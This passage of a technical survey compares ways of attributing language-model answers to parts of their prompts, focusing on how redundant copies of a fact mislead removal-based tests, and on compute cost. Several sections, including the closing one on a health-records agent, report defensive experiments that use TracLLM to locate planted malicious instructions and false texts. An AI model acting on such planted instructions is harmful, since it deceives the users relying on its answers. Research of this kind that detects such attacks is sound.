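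At k = 1, the test repeats the leave-one-out measurement, so no other method can do better, and the test doesn't reveal leave-one-out's failure on copies. The tests in *AttriBoT* go further and use leave-one-out as the correct answer. Liu and colleagues identify the units with unusually high leave-one-out scores and check whether faster methods rank the same units highly. This suits their aim of approximating leave-one-out, but it would penalize a method for finding both A and A′.

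In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that every removal test is itself an attribution method, so it only measures how well two methods agree. On film-review sentences, they found the same pattern as Pham and colleagues. Leave-one-out scored best when the test deleted words, and input marginalisation scored best when the test replaced them with BERT's substitutes. A third method, HEDGE, scores a span of text by replacing the other words with padding. It came last in both cases, but first when the test used padding in the same way.

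They conclude that nobody should use such tests to rank methods. This seems too strict when the reader wants to know the effect of deletion itself. The question of which two passages lower the answer's probability most when deleted together has a definite answer, which in the example is A and A′. But the test has to delete two passages at once to find it.

### Predicting the effect of random removals

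The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests all the scores together instead of only the highest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted it from work on training data. They draw random sets of units to keep, S₁ to Sₘ, and add up the attribution scores of the units in each set. They then compare these sums with the measured outputs:

LDS = rank correlation between [sum of scores in Sⱼ] and [v(Sⱼ)]

A value of 1 means that the scores put the sets in exactly the right order. The test removes about half of the units at a time, so it sometimes removes both copies of a passage. This favours methods that give the copies credit when there are two, but the advantage disappears as the number of copies grows. The table gives the LDS over all possible sets for the example above, and for a version with five copies of A that together still add 0.80.

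| Scores | Two copies and W | Five copies and W |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Shapley values | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Banzhaf values | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| The same score for every passage | 0.87 | 0.48 |

With five copies, 62 of the 64 possible sets keep at least one copy, so the output depends almost entirely on whether W is present. Leave-one-out gives credit only to W and therefore predicts the order of the outputs nearly perfectly. Each copy has a Shapley value of 0.16, so the sum is 0.64 for four copies without W and 0.26 for one copy with W. The actual outputs are in the opposite order, at 0.85 and 0.95 respectively.

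In the two-copy column, giving all three passages the same score yields a higher rank correlation than the exact Shapley values, even though W adds only an eighth as much as the fact in A. Rank correlation depends on which set has the higher output, not on the size of the difference, so W's small but consistent effect strongly influences the result. No additive scores can reach a correlation of 1 here, because A alone, A′ alone and both together all give the same output.

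A high LDS on repetitive input is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the decisive passage. Testing more random sets would not help, since the table already includes every set. A better test would deliberately include sets that remove all copies of a fact.

### Retraining after removal

An older approach tried to solve a different problem, that a model may fail on shortened inputs simply because they look strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

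1. Score every pixel in the training and test images.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image with an average colour.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered images.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a classifier trained after random removal.

Removing the inputs that a good attribution method ranks highest should lower accuracy faster than removing inputs at random. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three image collections, removing 10% to 90% of the pixels and training five times for each condition. Several popular methods did no better than random. In the random-removal control on ImageNet, removing 90% of the pixels lowered accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but retraining the classifier on such images raised it to 63.53%.

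That recovery also reveals the weakness of ROAR. Images contain so much repeated information that a new classifier can still classify them with a tenth of the pixels. Suppose the original text model uses only A. If a researcher removes A from every example and retrains, the new model can learn to use A′. Accuracy stays the same, so a correct score for A looks wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy might not fall until a whole set of redundant features was gone. They suggested looking for a sudden drop as the share of removed pixels grows.

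In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) modified ROAR to handle redundancy. Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." After ROAR masks "great", the retrained model can still use "liked", which may have had a low score originally. *Recursive ROAR* masks 10% of the tokens, retrains the model, calculates new scores on the masked text and repeats. Once "great" is masked, a good importance measure should rank "liked" highly, so that the next round masks it too.

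On artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same information, Recursive ROAR matched the best possible order of removal, while ordinary ROAR did worse. In tests of attention and gradient scores on eight text datasets, the two versions differed most clearly on long hospital records, where the task was to detect diabetes. Gradient scores beat random masking there only under the recursive version.

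Removing 10% of tokens at a time can still leave copies behind, because the scores are calculated only once within a step and may miss them. For the diabetes records, Madsen and colleagues also masked one token at a time, using RoBERTa and *integrated gradients*, a method that averages gradients between a blank input and the real one. The model's performance was 65% after they masked about 51 tokens in one step, but 55% after they masked only ten tokens one by one and recalculated the scores each time.

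Recalculation works best if the method initially gives at least one copy a high score, which leave-one-out doesn't do. In the example with A, A′ and W, leave-one-out removes W first, and A and A′ then both score 0. It finds the fact only after a tie-break happens to remove one copy. In a prompt with 50 irrelevant passages, that could take many rounds.

Madsen and colleagues describe other limits of Recursive ROAR. It tests a series of retrained models, so it provides little information about the particular model someone wants to explain. The masking can also leak the label. If the scores lead to masking "bad" in all the negative reviews, any review that still contains the word must be positive, and the retrained model can learn this. No method did best in every case. On a scale where 0% means no better than random masking and 100% is the maximum, integrated gradients scored 56.7% on SNLI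 with RoBERTa and −13.9% with an LSTM.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) avoid repeated retraining by training a classifier only once. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens in the other half, from none to all. The trained model can then handle any pattern of masking, and they use a statistical test to check that masked inputs are not out of distribution for it. They kept the recalculation step because of redundancy. Across 16 datasets, methods that mask tokens generally did better than those based on gradients. But this approach requires control over training, and training on masked text may also make the model better at using one copy of repeated information when another is removed.

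Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more basic problem with ROAR scores. They blurred the maps of pixel scores, which cannot add information about the classifier, yet the ROAR result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons with one kind of blurring and in 74 with another. This is apparently because blurring makes ROAR remove solid patches. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random, accuracy after retraining was 71% if the removed pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a single rectangle. Neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, so a method can do well on ROAR by removing them together, even if its scores reflect nothing about the model.

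### When the scores change but the answer does not

Stability tests need no retraining. In the version described earlier, Sengupta and colleagues duplicate, paraphrase or reorder parts of a prompt and keep the cases in which the output stays the same. A reliable attribution method should then give similar scores before and after the change.

Ju and colleagues object that the same answer does not imply the same computation. A two-label classifier that chose at random would still give the same label half the time. To show that different computations can give the same answer in practice, they built a two-part classifier. One part selects 20% of the words in a film-review sentence, and the other receives only those words and predicts the label. The words used for the prediction are therefore known.

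They then searched for substitutions that kept the meaning and the label but changed the selection as much as possible. With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the sentences had a version whose selection shared no words with the original selection, even when synonyms counted as matches. With 20% replaced, the share was 50.5%. For such a pair, an accurate attribution method would have to give different scores, so a stability test would mark the method as unreliable.

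The experiment shows that the objection is right in principle, but not how often ordinary paraphrases have this effect, because Ju and colleagues searched for the worst cases. They propose making stability tests fairer by using models trained to resist such substitutions and by leaving out predictions with low confidence, though neither guarantees that the computation stays the same.

Researchers still use stability to judge explanation methods. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) includes it in a five-level scheme, on the grounds that a fragile method leads people to conflicting conclusions. This is a good practical reason to want stable scores, but it doesn't help a tester determine whether the method or the model caused a change in scores.

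Measuring v can answer part of that question for perturbation methods. After reordering the passages, a tester can run the model on the same sets of passages as before. If v is the same for every set, the exact scores must be the same too, and any difference between the estimates comes from sampling. If v has changed, the scores should change with it. A long prompt has too many sets to check, but a sample that includes removing whole groups would catch many of the changes.

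Duplication needs a different comparison, because adding A′ rightly lowers the score of A. A fair duplication test would compare the effect of removing the fact altogether, which should stay the same and is 1 with or without the copy.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by inserting the evidence themselves. If a researcher inserts an instruction to give a false answer and the model then gives that answer, the instruction almost certainly caused it. If the researcher inserts several copies of the instruction, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues, the researcher knows only that the copies as a group caused the answer, not which copy the model used.

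Editing the evidence gives a different kind of known answer, which Abbas and colleagues used to separate claims based on the model's memory from claims based on the passage. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite with 64 random removals per claim had an AUROC of 0.507, close to chance and slightly below leave-one-out's 0.541. Averaging over more removals does not help when the model also has the information in memory.

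Planted evidence may also differ from what models normally encounter. Madsen, Meade and colleagues point out that a method that finds an artificial clue inserted into real text may still fail on ordinary inputs. The alternative is to find repetition that already exists in real documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Fact, Many Places* for 420 questions from two benchmarks of long documents with charts and tables. These benchmarks record where the evidence for each answer is, usually as if each fact appeared only once.

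In a test sample from one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions had a fact that also appeared outside the recorded location, typically in a sentence that restated a chart. The figure for the other benchmark was 28.1%. Claude, an AI model, labelled the questions. Two people who checked a sample confirmed most of the copies, but they also found copies in 2 of 15 questions from each benchmark that Claude had marked as having none, so the true rates are probably higher.

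For questions that a model had answered correctly, Yuan and colleagues then covered either the recorded location or every known copy. The table shows how often the model still gave the correct answer. The last column is for facts whose key wording appeared only in the recorded location.

| Model | Copies exist, recorded location covered | Copies exist, all covered | No copies, recorded location covered |
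|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Covering only one location would have suggested that most of these answers did not depend on the document. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of them survived that test but failed once all the copies were covered. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, but the gap is large for all four models. The answers that survived even then may have come from memory, inference or copies that the labelling missed.

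Repetition also affects benchmarks that use removal to decide which evidence is correct. Yuan and colleagues describe one, DocAttriBench, that masks parts of a page in turn, measures how much less likely the answer becomes, and filters out unclear cases, including those where information is repeated on the page. They found that benchmarks built by masking contain too few questions with repeated evidence. Such a benchmark would make leave-one-out look more reliable than it is, because it excludes many of the inputs on which leave-one-out fails.

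Labels that omit copies can also change how models rank. When Yuan and colleagues gave credit for citing an equivalent source, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B rose from 20th to 4th among 91 systems, and GPT-4.1-mini fell from 10th to 21st.

The obvious remedy is to cover all the copies of a fact together, which requires finding them first. An automatic search with a checking step achieved 78% of the additional effect of covering every labelled copy. Covering every place where the key wording appeared lowered answer survival at least as much, but it hid three times the area, so it may also have removed other useful information.

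Yuan and colleagues separate three questions: whether the answer needs one location, whether it depends on the fact, and which location the model read. Covering one location tests whether the answer needs it, and covering all of them tests whether the answer depends on the fact. No combination of removals shows which location the model read. A model like Ju and colleagues' two-part classifier could provide a known answer to that question, because its second part receives only the selected words. A researcher could plant A and A′ in the input, see which copy the prediction was based on, and check whether an attribution method gives that copy more credit.

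## What the extra model runs cost

The compute a perturbation method needs depends on the number of model runs and the length of each input. For n units, leave-one-out takes n + 1 forward passes, one on the full input and one for each removal. Removing every pair as well takes n(n − 1)/2 more. Computing exact Shapley values takes 2ⁿ passes, and estimating them from m sampled orders of the units takes about mn. For methods that fit a surrogate model, such as ContextCite and KernelSHAP, the researcher chooses the number of masks, but too few make the fit unreliable.

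### A prompt of 500 sentences

Suppose a prompt contains 500 sentences of 40 tokens each, or 20,000 tokens. The table leaves out the question and the answer, which the model also processes in every pass.

| Method | Forward passes | Tokens processed | Multiple of the full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence on its own | 500 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 32 random masks | 32 | 320,000 | 16 |
| Leave-one-out | 501 | 10 million | 500 |
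| 25 sampled orders | 12,500 | 125 million | 6,300 |
| All pairs, on top of leave-one-out | 124,750 | 2.5 billion | 124,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | – | – |

The number of passes alone can be a misleading measure of compute, because passes differ in length. Leave-one-out takes only one more pass than scoring each sentence on its own, but it processes 500 times as much text because every pass contains nearly the whole prompt. Passes with random masks or sampled orders contain half the prompt on average. The first row slightly understates the amount of text, since a question and answer of 100 tokens would add 50,000 tokens over 500 passes.

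Leave-one-out also scales badly with input length. Doubling the number of sentences doubles both the number of passes and the length of each, so the model processes four times as many tokens. With a fixed number of masks, it processes only twice as many.

Attributing a long answer need not take many more model runs than attributing a short one. A single pass gives the probability of every token in the response, so the same set of removals can be used to score the sources of each statement separately.

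### AttriBoT's shortcuts

AttriBoT combines several ways to make leave-one-out cheaper. Liu and colleagues estimate that a forward pass takes 2PT arithmetic operations, where P is the number of parameters in the model and T the number of tokens it reads. For C units of T tokens each, leave-one-out then takes

2PT × C(C − 1)

operations. (They don't count the pass on the full input, which the model makes anyway when it writes the response.) With a 70-billion-parameter model and the 500-sentence prompt, this comes to about 1.4 × 10¹⁸.

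*Caching* avoids repeated work. At each attention layer, a transformer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, which later tokens use. These vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so removing sentence 300 leaves the keys and values of the first 299 sentences unchanged, and the model can reuse them. In theory this halves the work on average, a speedup of 2, but Liu and colleagues measured about 1.6. The scores stay the same apart from small rounding errors. Random masks gain very little from caching because, on average, two of them agree on only one sentence before they first differ.

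*Hierarchical attribution* scores whole paragraphs first, keeps the highest-scoring ones and then scores only their sentences. If each paragraph has H sentences and the method keeps a fraction β of the paragraphs, the speedup is

H(C − 1) / [(β²H + 1)C − βH − H]

Suppose the 500 sentences form 50 paragraphs of ten and the method keeps five paragraphs. It needs 50 passes for the paragraphs and 50 short ones for the sentences in the five it keeps. These process about 1.1 million tokens instead of 10 million, a speedup of 9.3. If the number of paragraphs kept stays fixed as the prompt grows, the speedup approaches H, the number of sentences per paragraph.

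*Proxy modelling* runs the removals on a smaller model, which scores the large model's response. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one reduces compute by a factor of about 9, and a 1-billion-parameter one reduces it by a factor of 70. On HotpotQA, sentence scores from Llama models of these two sizes correlated at 0.94 and 0.88 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. Mistral 7B, from a different family, was a somewhat worse proxy.

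A more cautious version uses the small model to choose candidates and the large one to rescore them. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those with unusually high scores under the large model. HotpotQA prompts averaged 41 sentences.

Combining these methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. Attribution then took about a thirtieth as long as generating the response, which a large model produces one token at a time. At a similar speedup, agreement with the sentences that people had marked as evidence in HotpotQA fell by only 10%.

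Liu and colleagues cut Wikipedia articles to ten paragraphs and left out scientific papers with 60 or more, because exact leave-one-out scores were impractical for longer texts. The accuracy of the shortcuts is therefore least certain on long prompts, where they save the most computation.

### When pruning discards both copies

Discarding paragraphs changes how a method treats redundant units, but caching does not. Suppose A and A′, the two passages that name Heath Ledger, are in different paragraphs. Removing either paragraph alone leaves the answer unchanged, so both score 0 and the method discards both. Exact leave-one-out would also score them 0, but it would keep them in the prompt, so a later test could still detect them.

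The correlation of 0.97 between paragraph scores and summed sentence scores on HotpotQA does not rule this out. In documents that repeat facts, the effect on the correlation would depend on where the copies were:

| Location of A and A′ | Paragraph scores | Summed sentence scores | Result of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different paragraphs | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Both passages disappear |
| Same paragraph | 1 | 0 | The paragraph survives, but both sentences score 0 |

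Only duplicates within the same paragraph would lower the correlation, so even a value of 0.97 on documents full of repeated facts would offer little reassurance.

Checking the pruning directly requires no extra model runs, because the method already has to compute the probability of the answer from the shortened prompt before it scores the remaining sentences. If that probability is far below its original value, pruning has removed something the answer depended on.

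Pruning can also raise a copy's score. If the birthplace passage B is in the same paragraph as A, the method keeps that paragraph because of B and discards the one with A′. A is then the only remaining source for the actor's name, so it scores 1 instead of 0. Pruning gives a more useful result here than the exact calculation, but only because of how the author divided the text into paragraphs.

Redundancy can also make a proxy model's attribution scores differ from the large model's. If the large model's weights encode who played the Joker and the proxy's do not, the large model can answer without the only passage that names Ledger. That passage could then score close to 0 for the large model and high for the proxy.

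### TracLLM's search

TracLLM also scores groups before single passages, but by default it takes the highest of three scores: leave-one-out, the group on its own, and a Shapley estimate. A group that contains one of several copies therefore still gets credit. If K is the number of passages to find, the search works as follows:

1. Halve the text repeatedly until there are more than K groups.
2. Score the groups and keep the K highest.
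3. Split each remaining group in two and score again, until every group is a single passage.

For 500 sentences and K = 5, this takes seven rounds with at most ten groups in each. With 20 sampled orders per round, the Shapley estimates take about 1,400 passes and 4.5 million tokens. Sampling 20 orders of the 500 sentences directly would take 10,000 passes and 100 million tokens. Much of the saving comes from the later rounds, where the prompt is short.

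Wang and colleagues timed the methods on a server with four A100 GPUs, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and prompts with five planted texts. The table gives the average seconds per response.

| Method | NQ | MuSiQue | QMSum | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage on its own | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out | 33 | 192 | 182 | 464 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 180 | 411 | 362 | 648 |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 304 | 1,876 | 1,703 | 4,280 |
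| TracLLM | 144 | 404 | 359 | 645 |

TracLLM found about as much of the planted text as 20 full orders did, and took between a seventh and a half of the time. On an artificial prompt of 40,000 words, the full orders took 18 times as long as TracLLM.

TracLLM was slower than leave-one-out on all four datasets, but the gap narrows as the number of passages grows. Its Shapley estimates require processing a little over 200 times the length of the prompt, regardless of the number of passages, while leave-one-out processes about n times that length for n passages. The two methods should therefore take about the same time at a little over 200 passages. The measured times roughly fit this estimate. TracLLM took 4.4 times as long as leave-one-out on NQ, with 50 passages, and 1.4 times as long on NarrativeQA, with about 185.

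Scoring each passage on its own, the fastest method in the table, also did well with five planted texts but was less reliable with only one. In that case it found 84% of the passages with planted instructions and 78% of the false texts, compared with 93% and 92% for TracLLM. It also misses complementary passages. But it takes only a few seconds per response, so it is a useful way to look for copies before trying a slower method.

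TracLLM returns only K passages per search, so finding more than K planted instructions takes repeated searches. Wang and colleagues planted ten instructions, deleted the five passages TracLLM returned, and searched again as long as the model still gave the wrong answer. This took 2.11 searches on average and found 80% of the planted instructions. The deletions cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

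### The price of interactions

Methods that score combinations need more passes. SPEX uses about

3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log(n)

masks with the settings that Kang and colleagues chose. Butler and colleagues put this at about 20,000 passes for 100 units. The number grows slowly with n, so 500 sentences would need roughly 27,000. At half a prompt per pass, that is about 270 million tokens.

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many passes as SPEX, which at 100 units is fewer than the 4,950 needed to remove every pair. It was only about 3 times faster for a small text classifier and 5 times faster for a model that matches images with captions. When both methods use the same number of passes, SPEX is often faster.

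### Better estimates from the same number of runs

KernelSHAP favours sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) introduced a variant called Leverage SHAP. For an input of n units, it picks a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, draws a random set of that size, and runs the model on both that set and the units left out of it. They proved that Leverage SHAP reaches a guaranteed level of accuracy with a number of model runs proportional to n log(n), plus a term that grows with the accuracy required.

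Tests of Leverage SHAP used eight tabular datasets and decision-tree models, whose exact Shapley values are quick to compute. Its average error was about half that of the optimized KernelSHAP in the SHAP software. *Verified SHAP* (2026) compares both methods with exact values for neural networks and confirms that Leverage SHAP is more accurate there too.

At ten passes per unit, one of the settings Musco and Witter tested, the 500-sentence prompt would need 5,000 passes and 50 million tokens, five times as many tokens as leave-one-out. ContextCite can use far fewer masks only because it assumes that few sentences matter.

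Drawing all set sizes equally often does help with repeated facts. In a long prompt, the chance that a set leaves out all k copies is about 1/(k + 1). With five copies, this is one run in 6, compared with one in 32 for ContextCite.

The error guarantee is weaker for redundant input. Musco and Witter bound the squared error by εγ times the sum of the squared Shapley values. More passes reduce ε but not γ, which measures how badly an additive surrogate fits v. If every passage has an independent effect, γ is 0. For a 500-unit prompt in which only identical copies matter, γ by their definition is about 1 for two copies, 6.5 for five and 20 for ten. The values are the same if the answer instead requires all of those passages together.

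*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) also links the accuracy of KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP to how nearly linear v is. In simulations in *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), KernelSHAP was almost exact when the units' effects added up. When the units interacted, its accuracy stopped improving, and by 512 evaluations surrogates built from decision trees had overtaken it.

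Comparisons of estimators should count evaluations of v, since one sample can require many. A pair of opposite orders takes 2n evaluations, while a set and its complement take two. *Shapley Values* (2025) reports that paired orders give less noisy estimates per sample, but recommends paired sets when evaluating v takes up most of the computation.

Another option is to choose each removal based on earlier results. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to the outputs so far and picks the sets expected to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier version of this approach could spend hours or days on its own calculations, on top of the model runs. ShapleyOG cuts that overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. Given the same total time, it beats methods with fixed sampling rules when each evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second and a few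 thousand evaluations are enough. Many language models take at least that long. The method is attractive for repeated facts because it can concentrate on the few units that seem to matter, but each choice depends on earlier results, so the model runs cannot all happen at once.

### Explainers trained in advance

A trained explainer moves most of the computation from scoring to training. Seq2SHAP, the explainer for image-and-text models, takes 0.13 seconds per input, compared with 23.37 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 sampled sets. Each Seq2SHAP explanation takes two runs of the original model and one of the explainer.

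To train the explainer, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues first ran the original model on 512 sampled sets for each of more than 9,000 examples. That is over 4.6 million passes, or roughly 20 hours at the speed they measured for KernelSHAP on one GPU. Compared with KernelSHAP at 1,500 passes per input, the explainer saves computation only after about 3,100 explanations. But KernelSHAP was already very accurate with 200 passes, which took 3.30 seconds, and compared with that version the explainer saves computation only after about 23,000 explanations.

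The explainer's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the reference on a summary of how much the answer relied on text instead of the image, but errors in individual token scores can cancel out in such a summary. The explainer also uses the original model's internal vectors, so it requires open access to the model and must be retrained for each new one. If its training examples contain few repeated facts, there is little reason to expect it to divide credit among copies correctly.

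### Delay, price and access in live systems

The runs for leave-one-out, ContextCite and SPEX do not depend on each other, so with enough hardware they can all be done at once. This cuts the wait to about that of a single pass but does not lower the bill. TracLLM must finish each round before it starts the next, and recalculating scores after every deletion must also be done step by step.

If a provider charged $1 per million input tokens, running the model once on the full 500-sentence prompt would cost $0.02. Explaining one answer would cost $0.32 with 32 masks, $10 with leave-one-out, $125 with 25 orders and about $2,500 with all pairs. These amounts scale with the provider's price, but their ratios stay the same unless the provider discounts cached text.

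Getting the necessary probabilities can be a bigger obstacle than price. To compute v(S), the caller needs the probability of an answer the model wrote earlier in response to a different prompt. Interfaces that return only text, or probabilities only for newly generated tokens, don't provide this. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer after each removal and measured its similarity to the original with BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences. When the planted texts came in pairs that worked only together, TracLLM still found 95% of the planted instructions and 91% of the false texts.

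Another workaround is to generate several answers and count how often the original one appears. But if its true probability is 0.9, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of 0.07, which would hide many small effects. Generating 20 answers also multiplies the number of runs by 20. An open proxy model can score the closed model's answer with fewer runs, but the scores then describe the proxy.

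The difficulty largely disappears if the output is already a number. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) had models forecast events and explain their reasoning in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*. They reran each model with only some of its stated claims and used Leverage SHAP to measure how much each claim affected the forecast. The method needs no access to a model's internals, and they applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 and other models. An explanation typically contained 10 to 20 or more claims, so the number of runs stayed manageable.

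Leave-one-out takes much more computation on long agent histories. If a history of 200,000 tokens is made up of 5,000 sentences of 40 tokens each, leave-one-out would run the model 5,000 times and process about a billion tokens to explain one action. Scoring 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each would reduce this to about 20 million. But agents often repeat facts in their notes and summaries, and a step may score low because another step contains the same fact. Discarding low-scoring steps at this stage could therefore easily remove every copy of an important fact.

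### Monitoring every response or investigating a few

A service that checks every response can afford only a small multiple of its normal cost. Even with 32 masks, it would have to process 16 times as much prompt text as it did to answer. Small proxy models, trained explainers and scoring each passage on its own are more realistic options.

It is also worth running the model once more with no passages. This gives v(N) − v(nothing), the total effect of the context. If this is large but the leave-one-out scores add up to much less, the prompt probably contains interchangeable sources, and the response needs a closer look. The check can miss such sources, because complementary passages can make up the shortfall. With A, A′ and B, for example, the scores add up to exactly the total effect.

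An investigator with only a few suspicious responses can spend minutes or hours on each. Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM for this purpose on an agent that works with health records, after planting three malicious entries among the 50 remembered examples in its prompt. Across five kinds of attack, TracLLM found at least 98% of the planted entries. Deleting all the suspected entries together takes little computation compared with finding them. When the researchers deleted the five entries that TracLLM ranked highest, the attacks' success rate fell from between 74% and 93% to between 0% and 7%.
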